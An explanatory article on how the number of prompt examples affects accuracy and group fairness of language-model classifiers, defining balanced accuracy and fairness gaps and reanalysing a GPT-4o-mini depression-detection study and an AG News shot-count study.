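# How the number of examples in a prompt affects the accuracy and group fairness of large language model classifiers

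## What are few-shot prompting, balanced accuracy and group fairness?

Few-shot prompting gets a large language model to do a task by including a few solved examples in its prompt. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, and the prompt is the text a user gives it. In classification, the model assigns texts or records labels from a fixed set, and each solved example is a case with its correct label. Few-shot prompting needs only a handful of labelled cases, while conventional machine learning usually needs many. When the cases are people, such as job applicants, borrowers or defendants, accuracy is only part of what matters, because mistakes may affect one group more than another. Group fairness refers to criteria that compare a classifier's results between groups.

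### From a prompt to a label

A classification prompt usually opens with an instruction, continues with the labelled examples and ends with the case that still needs a label. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, call the instruction a directive and the examples exemplars or shots. Another common word for the examples is demonstrations. Their number is the shot count, k. Here is an invented prompt with k = 1, for screening applicants to a bookkeeping job:

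```
Decide whether the applicant is qualified for the bookkeeping job.
Answer yes or no.

Applicant: six years in accounts payable, payroll certificate
Qualified: yes

Applicant: two years in a warehouse, evening course in bookkeeping
Qualified:
```

With k = 3 the prompt grows by two demonstrations, and everything else stays as it was:

```
Decide whether the applicant is qualified for the bookkeeping job.
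Answer yes or no.

Applicant: six years in accounts payable, payroll certificate
Qualified: yes

Applicant: four years as a school cook, hygiene certificate
Qualified: no

Applicant: one year in telephone sales, degree in history
Qualified: no

Applicant: two years in a warehouse, evening course in bookkeeping
Qualified:
```

Both prompts end where the last label belongs, and the model supplies that label by continuing the text. A zero-shot prompt (k = 0) would contain only the instruction and the last applicant. With models tuned for conversation, experimenters can instead write the demonstrations as a made-up chat history, in which each case is a user message and each label is the model's reply. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) describe this arrangement in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*.

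The two prompts differ in both length and label balance, which is the share of demonstrations with the positive label. Label balance is 100% in the shorter prompt and 33% in the longer one. With a single demonstration it can only be 0% or 100%, and an odd number of demonstrations cannot be split evenly between two labels.

Adding demonstrations to a prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. In fine-tuning, by contrast, engineers adjust the weights using a labelled dataset, typically of thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew the now standard distinction between zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot use in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit, so prompts with one, three or five fall below their usual range. People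 often call this use of demonstrations in-context learning, but Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" can mislead, since the demonstrations may only specify a task the model could already perform.

Demonstrations come from a pool of labelled cases, which an experimenter should keep separate from the test cases. A draw is one selection from the pool, and a trial is one run of the classifier over the test cases with one draw. Studies differ in how often they make a new draw. Brown and colleagues picked new demonstrations at random for each test case, whereas the random-selection method in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) by Li, Zhang and colleagues uses one fixed set throughout.

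The model outputs text, or a set of probabilities over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and software has to turn that output into a label. One method uses the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42, "Yes" 0.03 and "no" 0.30, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. Proboszcz and Cichosz add up the probabilities for each word's spellings, then rescale the totals so they sum to one. In this example the positive label gets 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, which is above one half, so the applicant is classified as qualified. This method yields a label whenever at least one of the expected words has some probability, and it lets the user move the threshold away from one half.

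The other method is to let the model write freely and then search its text for the expected words. This is easy when the whole answer is "yes", but if the model writes "No payroll certificate, but yes, qualified", a search for the first match returns the wrong label. Schulhoff and colleagues note that the last match may work better when the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, and that some developers use a second language model to extract the label.

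Some answers contain no usable label, and papers handle these parse failures differently. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, exclude them from the calculation. When Proboszcz and Cichosz read labels from text, they assign parse failures the negative label, which is the more common one in all their datasets. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports accuracy both with failures excluded and with failures counted as errors, because failures may not occur at random. The choice matters for group comparisons, as an example below will show.

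### Why accuracy needs balancing

Set each predicted label beside the true one and every case falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a real positive that the classifier labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a real positive that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a real negative labelled positive, and a true negative (TN) is a real negative labelled negative. Two rates follow from these counts:

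TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real positives that the classifier labels positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it labels positive. The true negative rate, or specificity, is one minus the FPR.

Plain accuracy is the share of all cases that get the right label. If p stands for the share of real positives in the test set, accuracy can be written as

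accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

and the trouble is visible in the formula. When p is small, the first term hardly counts. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard illustration: where 95% of cases are negative, a classifier that labels everything negative is 95% accurate and finds no positives whatever. Balanced accuracy removes p and gives the two classes equal weight:

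balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2

The all-negative classifier now gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50. So, on average, does any classifier that ignores the case in front of it. If it hands out positive labels at random to 30% of cases, its TPR and FPR are both 0.30 and the average is 0.50 again. That makes 0.50 the floor against which to read the number, however rare the positives are. (A score well below 0.50 would mean that the classifier has the labels backwards.)

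Accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank the same classifiers differently. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two automated judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 items, of which 83 are real violations. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.92, higher than either.

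Balanced accuracy does not measure what proportion of positive labels are wrong, which matters to anyone who has to act on each one. Only 63 of Judge A's 196 flags are correct, so about two in three are false. Balanced accuracy also treats a missed positive rate of 10% as being as bad as a false positive rate of 10%. In hiring or medicine, somebody should decide deliberately whether that is right.

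### Three fairness criteria and a worked example

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) sets out the fairness criteria that most later literature uses. In the definitions here, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the predicted label (for both, 1 is positive and 0 is negative), and G is the group, either A or B. P(E | F) is the probability of E among the cases where F holds.

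Equal opportunity holds when real positives in both groups have the same chance of a positive label, so that the TPRs are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for real negatives, so that the FPRs are equal too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Demographic parity leaves the true label out and requires only that both groups receive positive labels at the same rate:

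P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Real classifiers rarely meet any of these criteria exactly, so researchers report how far they are from meeting them. The TPR gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' TPRs. The FPR gap and the demographic parity gap are calculated the same way, from the groups' FPRs and their rates of positive predictions.

Suppose the bookkeeping classifier screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 40 are qualified and 60 are not, and the classifier produces 32 true positives and 12 false positives. In group B, 20 are qualified and 80 are not, and it produces 14 true positives and 24 false positives.

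| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 32/40 = 0.80 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| FPR | 12/60 = 0.20 | 24/80 = 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Share labelled positive | 44/100 = 0.44 | 38/100 = 0.38 | 0.06 |

The classifier fails all three criteria. It is more likely to reject qualified applicants from group B than those from the other group, and more likely to accept unqualified ones. Its balanced accuracy across all 200 applicants is about 0.75, which doesn't reflect its performance on either group.

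The demographic parity gap is the smallest of the gaps, but this doesn't show that the classifier is fair. Each group's share of positive labels depends on how many of its members are really positive as well as on the classifier's errors. If group B's rates matched group A's, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, the classifier would label 16 + 16 = 32 of group B positive. Both error gaps would disappear, but the demographic parity gap would double to 0.12. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 0.20, because 40% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly for this reason. They add that an employer could satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Demographic parity is still useful when the true labels are themselves suspect, for instance if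 they record the past decisions of a prejudiced panel, because equal error rates would then only measure agreement with the panel.

Equal opportunity depends on which label counts as positive. Hardt and colleagues use the positive label for an outcome people want, such as a loan or a job, so the criterion requires that those who deserve it receive it at the same rate in each group. If the positive label is instead "will reoffend", the same formula compares how often the classifier correctly flags reoffenders in each group and leaves out the people it wrongly flags. Equalized odds covers both kinds of error and stays the same if the labels are swapped.

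Papers also differ in how they reduce equalized odds to a single number. Tenorio and colleagues take the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, while Li and colleagues take their average. Both methods give 0.10 in the example, but with a TPR gap of 0.10 and an FPR gap of 0.02, the first would give 0.10 and the second 0.06. For more than two groups, *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) takes the largest TPR difference between any two groups and subtracts it from one, so that a higher score means a fairer classifier.

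An absolute gap doesn't show which group has the higher rate. If group B's FPR were 0.10 instead of 0.30, the FPR gap would still be 0.10, but group B's balanced accuracy would rise to 0.80, the same as group A's. The classifier would then miss a larger share of qualified applicants in group B than in group A but accept a smaller share of unqualified ones. With an FPR of 0.30, it makes both errors more often in group B.

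Parse failures can also affect the comparison. Suppose the model gave no readable answer for four of the six qualified applicants in group B who did not receive a positive label. Counting these four as errors leaves group B's TPR at 14/20 = 0.70. Excluding them raises it to 14/16, or 0.88, which moves group B from behind group A to ahead of it, even though no label has changed.

### A classifier with no gaps

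A classifier that labels every applicant qualified has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1 in both groups. The TPR gap, the FPR gap and the demographic parity gap are all zero, so it satisfies every criterion above. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 in each group because it ignores the applications. Labelling everyone unqualified gives the same gaps and balanced accuracy. Hardt and colleagues point out that constant predictions satisfy equalized odds trivially, and Tenorio and colleagues treat fairness figures as uninformative when a model gives every case the same label.

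The same problem arises in less extreme cases. If the original classifier decides for a random half of the applicants and the rest automatically get a "yes", the TPRs become 0.90 and 0.85 on average, and the FPRs 0.60 and 0.65. Every gap halves, to 0.05 for the two error rates and 0.03 for demographic parity, but balanced accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in group A and from 0.70 to 0.60 in group B. A table that listed only the gaps would show an improvement in fairness, even though unqualified applicants in both groups now get through far more often and the classifier is no better at distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants in either group. A gap therefore has to be read alongside each group's balanced accuracy, and a narrower gap is good news only if that accuracy has held up.

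## What happened to accuracy and to gender and race gaps at one, three and five examples?

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared prompts with one, three and five examples and measured the results by gender and by race. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, interview transcripts and asked it whether each person was depressed. With a plain prompt, balanced accuracy hardly changed as they added examples. With two longer prompts, it fell at five examples. Their fairness score for women and men rose from 0.93 to 0.98 with the plain prompt, but that score ignores false positives. The gap in false positive rates, which can be calculated from the published figures, did not close.

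### The interviews

The transcripts come from DAIC-WOZ, part of a larger collection that Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room (WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz"). The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies distributes the data to academics and other non-profit researchers. Its download page, *DAIC-WOZ Database*, lists 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes, averaging 16 minutes.

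Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms scored from 0 to 24. The technical documentation, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, defines a score of 10 or more as depressed. The "true" label is therefore self-reported, and no clinician confirmed it. Depressed is the positive label, so a false positive is someone the classifier wrongly flags as depressed.

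In the official training and development sets combined, depression is more common among women (24 of 63, or 38%) than among men (19 of 79, or 24%), according to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the official test set, the rates are almost equal, at 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men.

Researchers use these interviews widely. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for language-based depression detection came from this family of datasets. The paper also shows how little can be concluded from a small test set. Ishikawa and Duke tried 96 model configurations on the extended version of the data, which has an official test set of 56 people, and the configuration that did best in cross-validation came twentieth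 on the official test.

Another difficulty is that classifiers can learn from the interviewer's lines. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on Ellie's lines alone. On the development set, one type of classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.88 from Ellie's words and 0.85 from the participants' own. The version trained on Ellie's words relied heavily on a few questions, such as whether the person still goes to therapy, because Ellie's follow-ups depend on the participant's earlier answers. On the test set, that type again scored higher with Ellie's words than with the participants' (0.62 against 0.59), but another type scored lower (0.53 against 0.68). GPT-4o-mini saw at most five labelled interviews, so it had much less opportunity to learn such a shortcut than a classifier trained on the whole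 dataset, but Junias and colleagues did not test what it based its answers on.

### Prompts, trials and the comparison model

Each demonstration was another participant's conversation with its label, so a five-shot prompt put five interviews in front of the one to classify. Junias and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions:

- The unguided prompt told the model that it was an expert mental health assistant and asked for a label of 0 or 1, based only on the language of the conversation.
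- The guided prompt added a list of cues to look for, including first-person pronouns, negative emotion words, repetition and a preference for the past tense.
- The guided prompt with ethical framing also told the model to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other protected characteristics, and to avoid stereotypes.

The experiment covered nine settings, three prompts at each of three shot counts, with 20 trials per setting. The demonstrations were stratified by gender and race so that the prompt would represent the groups evenly. That is impossible with one demonstration, and three or five cannot be split equally between the two genders. The paper does not report the label balance of the demonstrations.

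For comparison, they fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a much smaller language model with extra training on text about mental health. They cut each transcript into overlapping windows of 300 words, had the model classify every window and took a majority vote. To test it, they split the participants into five parts and evaluated each part with a model trained on the other four (five-fold cross-validation).

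### The gap between women and men

The table gives averages over 20 trials. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published TPR and balanced accuracy and do not appear in the paper itself.

| k | Prompt | TPR, women | TPR, men | Balanced accuracy, women | Balanced accuracy, men | Published fairness score | Recovered FPR, women | Recovered FPR, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
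| 1 | Unguided | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1 | Guided | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Guided, ethical framing | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | Unguided | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Guided | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Guided, ethical framing | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
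| 5 | Unguided | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 5 | Guided | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 5 | Guided, ethical framing | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Junias and colleagues call their fairness score "equalized odds", but they define it as one minus the TPR gap. That measures what Hardt and colleagues, whom they cite for it, call equal opportunity. The score doesn't include false positives, so it could be 1 even if the classifier wrongly flagged every non-depressed man and no non-depressed women.

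Rearranging the formula for balanced accuracy gives the missing rate:

FPR = 1 − (2 × balanced accuracy − TPR)

For men with the unguided prompt and one demonstration, this is 1 − (2 × 0.69 − 0.74) = 0.36. The formula also works for averages over trials. Because the published figures have two decimals, a recovered rate can be off by about 0.015 and a gap between two such rates by about 0.03.

With the unguided prompt, the TPR gap shrank from 0.07 at one demonstration to 0.02 at three and five. The FPR gap was 0.13, 0.16 and 0.14, which is no change after allowing for rounding. A score based on the larger of the two gaps, like the one Tenorio and colleagues use, would have been 0.87, 0.84 and 0.86. At every shot count, men without depression were much more likely than women without depression to be wrongly classified as depressed.

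The TPR gap also narrowed at first because the model missed more depressed women. Between one and three demonstrations, the women's TPR fell from 0.81 to 0.71 while the men's hardly changed, which raised the fairness score. At five demonstrations, the women's TPR was back up to 0.79 and the men's had risen slightly to 0.77, so only the comparison between one and five demonstrations shows a narrower gap without a real loss for either group.

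With the guided prompt, by contrast, going from one demonstration to five raised the FPR from 0.40 to 0.61 for men and from 0.29 to 0.54 for women. The TPR rose by only 0.07 in each group, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.63 for men and from 0.78 to 0.69 for women. The model labeled more people as depressed but was worse at distinguishing those who were depressed from those who weren't. Its fairness score was 0.95 with both one and five demonstrations. The FPR gap shrank from 0.11 to 0.07, but only because the FPR rose more for women than for men.

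Adding ethical framing did not prevent this. At five demonstrations, the prompt with that framing had a nearly perfect score of 0.99, with FPRs of 0.58 and 0.49. The drift did not appear with either guided prompt at three demonstrations, or with the unguided prompt at any number. The effect of going from three to five demonstrations therefore depended on the wording of the instructions, so it is hard to give one answer for five examples even within this study.

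### Who was in the test set?

Junias and colleagues say they left out three participants with no recorded gender and analysed 186. They give the distribution of depression and no depression as 23/62 for women and 19/82 for men. These figures add up to 186 if the second number in each pair counts only people without depression, but the total is 144 if it counts everyone in the group.

Precision, the share of flagged people who are really depressed, can help decide between these readings because it depends on how common depression is in the group. With one example and the unguided prompt, 23 depressed women among 62 would give 0.81 × 23 = 18.6 true positives and 0.23 × 39 = 9.0 false positives, for a precision of 0.67, which matches the published figure. If there were 62 women without depression in addition to the 23 with it, precision would be 0.57. In all nine settings, the "23 of 62" reading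 gives a precision for women within about 0.01 of the published figure, while the other reading gives one that is too low by at least 0.10. For men, with one example and the unguided prompt, "19 of 82" gives the published precision of 0.38, while the alternative gives 0.32.

About 37% of the women and 23% of the men whom GPT-4o-mini classified were probably depressed. Those rates are close to those in the training and development sets that Hu and colleagues describe. But we can't use precision to tell how many people were classified, because a smaller group with the same mix would give the same result.

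The figure of 186 may instead come from someone counting all 47 people in the official test file as not depressed, since USC ICT released that file with each participant's gender but without depression labels. The whole database would then appear to contain 24 women with depression and 63 without, and 19 men with depression and 83 without. Removing three people could give exactly the published counts. This is a conjecture, but the precision of the original Mental-RoBERTa model (0.73 for women and 0.61 for men) fits these larger counts better than the smaller ones. If the conjecture is right, the two models were tested on different sets of people, and some of the labels for one of the models were wrong.

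The paper also describes the trials in two different ways. In one, N participants go in the prompt and the model classifies "the remaining participants", so the test set changes with every draw. In the other, all 20 trials use "a consistent held-out test set". The difference matters most for small groups, where moving one depressed person from the test set to the prompt can change the TPR noticeably.

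If the smaller counts are correct, moving from one demonstration to five with the guided prompt would find about three more of the 42 depressed participants and wrongly flag about 23 more of the 102 others. By the same counts, the unguided prompt with one demonstration produces a gender gap in false alarms even though the model would label about 45% of both women and men depressed, which is almost perfect demographic parity. Fewer of the men were depressed, so more of the men it flagged were false positives.

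Because these counts are low, small changes in the fairness score reflect very few people. A TPR gap of 0.07 between 23 women and 19 men amounts to one or two people, which is well within sampling error.

### Was GPT-4o-mini fairer than the fine-tuned model?

Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was both more accurate and less biased by gender than Mental-RoBERTa. They also retrained Mental-RoBERTa with two training objectives meant to make it fairer. The first, worst-group loss, has the model concentrate on whichever group it currently handles worst. The second, fairness-regularized loss, adds a penalty for differences between groups. Here the FPRs are again recovered from the published figures:

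| Classifier | TPR, women / men | Balanced accuracy, women / men | FPR, women / men | Published fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group loss | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, fairness-regularized loss | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, unguided, k = 1 | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.36 | 0.93 |

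GPT-4o-mini had higher balanced accuracy than the original Mental-RoBERTa for both genders, by 0.06 for women and 0.02 for men. Which model was fairer depends on the measure. Mental-RoBERTa had a TPR gap of 0.14 and an FPR gap of 0.02, while GPT-4o-mini had a TPR gap of 0.07 and an FPR gap of 0.13. Each model's larger gap is about the same size, but GPT-4o-mini's average gap is slightly larger. GPT-4o-mini also found many more of the depressed people; Mental-RoBERTa missed nearly half of the depressed women and more than half of the depressed men.

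Mental-RoBERTa with fairness-regularized loss has the best fairness score in the table and is close to useless, with balanced accuracy below 0.60. The authors themselves prefer worst-group loss because it keeps accuracy up. With that objective, Mental-RoBERTa was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o-mini for men and less accurate for women. (The precision figures suggest that the authors measured both retrained versions on samples with equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people. That does not distort balanced accuracy, but it is another difference between the rows.)

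### Results by race and ethnicity

For race and ethnicity, the fairness scores for African American and Hispanic participants are again one minus each group's TPR gap with White participants.

| k | Prompt | Balanced accuracy, African American | Balanced accuracy, Hispanic | Balanced accuracy, White | Score, African American | Score, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unguided | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
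| 1 | Guided | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Guided, ethical framing | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Unguided | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Guided | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Guided, ethical framing | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 5 | Unguided | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | Guided | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 5 | Guided, ethical framing | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

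The score for Hispanic participants rose under every prompt as examples were added, reaching 0.99 with the unguided prompt and 1.00 with ethical framing. But their balanced accuracy fell, from 0.69 to 0.63 with the unguided prompt and from 0.68 to 0.62 with ethical framing. With the guided prompt and no ethical framing, it fell to 0.59. At that level, the TPR is only 0.18 higher than the FPR, so the classifier was not much more likely to flag a Hispanic participant who was depressed than one who was not.

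The published race results don't include TPRs for GPT-4o-mini, so the FPRs can't be calculated. The difference between two groups' FPRs still can, because it equals the difference in their TPRs minus twice the difference in their balanced accuracies. With the unguided prompt and five demonstrations, the TPRs of Hispanic and White participants were within 0.01 of each other, and their balanced accuracies were 0.63 and 0.67. The FPR was therefore about 0.08 higher for Hispanic participants, despite the score of 0.99. With ethical framing and five demonstrations, the two groups had equal TPRs and a balanced accuracy of 0.62 each, so their FPRs were roughly equal too. That setting comes close to real equalized odds, but balanced accuracy was lower than with one demonstration, when it was 0.68 for Hispanic participants and 0.65 for White participants.

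These figures are also based on very little data. Only 3 of the 28 Hispanic participants were depressed (Junias et al.), so in any single trial the TPR for this group depends on at most three people. The original Mental-RoBERTa detected none of the three, which gave it a TPR of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

African American participants had the highest balanced accuracy of the three groups in every setting. With the unguided prompt and one demonstration, the TPR gap between them and White participants was 0.26, almost certainly in African American participants' favour. The reverse would require an FPR above 0.6 for White participants, about twice the rate for the whole sample. This direction implies that African American participants' FPR was about 0.10 lower than that of White participants. With ethical framing and five demonstrations, the TPR gap was down to 0.14, the FPR gap was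 still about 0.10, and African American participants' balanced accuracy had dropped by 0.10, so the score improved mainly because the best-served group's advantage shrank.

The most extreme case was Mental-RoBERTa trained with a fairness-regularized loss, which scored 0.98 for Hispanic and nearly 1.00 for African American participants. The recovered false positive rates are about 0.84 or 0.85 in all three groups, so the model labelled almost everyone as depressed.

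### What the authors concluded

Junias and colleagues describe the effect on gender gaps differently across the paper. The abstract says that ethical framing helps with one example but that more examples do not reduce disparities further. In the results section, they suggest that adding examples "could serve as an implicit debiasing strategy", though disparities remain on other measures. In the discussion, they write that disparities between women and men decreased at three and five examples with every prompt. The published scores partly support each version. The gender score rose and stayed up with the unguided prompt, but with the guided prompt it rose to 0.98 at three examples and returned to 0.95 at five.

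Their case for ethical framing rests on significance tests that their text and results table report differently. They write that, at one demonstration, the TPR difference between women and men was statistically significant with the unguided and guided prompts but not with ethical framing. The p-values in the table are 0.070, 0.088 and 0.377 respectively, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. By the same tests, the differences in balanced accuracy were significant in eight of the nine settings, always in women's favour, although the tests treat 20 trials on overlapping sets of people as independent. None of the reported tests compares different numbers of demonstrations.

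The authors are more cautious about race, concluding that neither the prompt nor the shot count effectively reduced the disparities, because the groups' balanced accuracies stayed apart. Yet on their fairness score, the change for Hispanic participants (0.87 to 0.99 with the unguided prompt) was more than twice the change they describe as a reduction for gender. By the standard they applied to race, the gender gap also persisted, since balanced accuracy remained 0.07 to 0.10 higher for women with the unguided prompt.

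The authors acknowledge that the study had too few Hispanic participants with depression, that one language model and one fine-tuned model cannot represent all models of their kinds, and that the results may not apply to speakers of other languages. They present the work as evidence that the right way to reduce bias depends on the model and the group, not that adding examples makes a classifier fair.

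### The same interviews with no demonstrations

*Underneath the Numbers* (Spitale, Cheong and Gunes, 2024), an earlier study, offers a zero-shot comparison. It tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Bard on DAIC-WOZ in late 2023. Each model rated the participant on the PHQ-8 scale, either without being told their gender or with one of two prompts that revealed it. ChatGPT was the most accurate. Without gender in the prompt, its accuracy was 0.79 for both women and men. When the prompt stated the participant's gender outright, accuracy fell to 0.73 for women and rose to 0.83 for men.

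GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy was higher for women, but in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of psychiatric screening, all five language models classified depression more accurately in men. Plain and balanced accuracy can differ, but that alone does not explain the contrast. On the smaller counts above, GPT-4o-mini's plain accuracy with the unguided prompt and one demonstration would also be higher for women, at about 0.79 against 0.66 for men.

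Spitale and colleagues reported equal opportunity and equalized odds as ratios of women's rates to men's, and treated values from 0.80 to 1.20 as acceptable. On DAIC-WOZ, all nine combinations of model and prompt fell within that range for equal opportunity, but five fell outside it for equalized odds, including all three for ChatGPT.

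## Does accuracy rise as examples are added?

The expectation that more demonstrations raise accuracy goes back to 2020, when Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3's results improved with the number of demonstrations on most of the tasks they tried. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a larger set. On CoQA, which tests reading comprehension through conversation, it scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. On both tests, the first demonstration raised the score more than all the later ones together.

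GPT-3 was not specifically trained to follow instructions, so an example in the prompt also showed it what kind of answer to give. Later models usually have that training, and the effect of giving them more examples is much harder to predict.

### Five models on 200 news articles

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models classify 200 news articles from AG News, a standard test collection, as World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The prompts contained 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 examples. Four of the models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout, from 2025. (8B and 70B are sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model.) The fifth was a Gemini model that the paper identifies only as "Flash Lite Latest", a label that Google can move to a new version.

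They scored the models by F1, which combines a category's precision (the share of articles assigned to it that belong in it) with its recall, or TPR.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A category with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.50 has an F1 of 0.64, which is below their ordinary average of 0.70 because the formula gives more weight to the lower number. The table shows macro F1, the plain average of the four categories' F1 scores. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

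| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

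Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 with no demonstrations, 0.86 with one and 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five models, but its score fell to 0.64 with two demonstrations and never fully recovered. Llama 4 Scout's best score also came with no demonstrations. Its scores rise and fall as demonstrations are added, although the abstract describes the decline as monotonic.

The two remaining models seem to follow the GPT-3 pattern, but their gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini gained 0.036 at its best shot count (p = 0.23) and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.052 (p = 0.12). These p-values are too low, because Dwivedi and Soni tested the best of five shot counts against zero. They estimate that detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

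When the number of examples rose from one to five, GPT-4o-mini improved by 0.07, Scout by 0.05 and Llama 3.3 70B by 0.03, while Gemini stayed level and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.03. The paper reports no statistical tests of these differences. Junias and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, to detect depression, and its balanced accuracy with the unguided prompt hardly changed over the same range. So a model that improves with more examples on one task may not improve on another.

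The authors tested each shot count with one fixed set of demonstrations, so the result of comparing two demonstrations with three could change if different ones were drawn. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of articles but not the choice of demonstrations, a limitation the authors acknowledge.

### Answers the software could not read

The table's scores for Llama 3.3 70B come from a second round of scoring. Dwivedi and Soni's original parser, the code that extracts labels from answers, failed on many of this model's answers, and the failure rate depended on the number of examples in the prompt.

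| k | Unreadable, original parser | Unreadable, corrected parser | F1, original parser | F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 2% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

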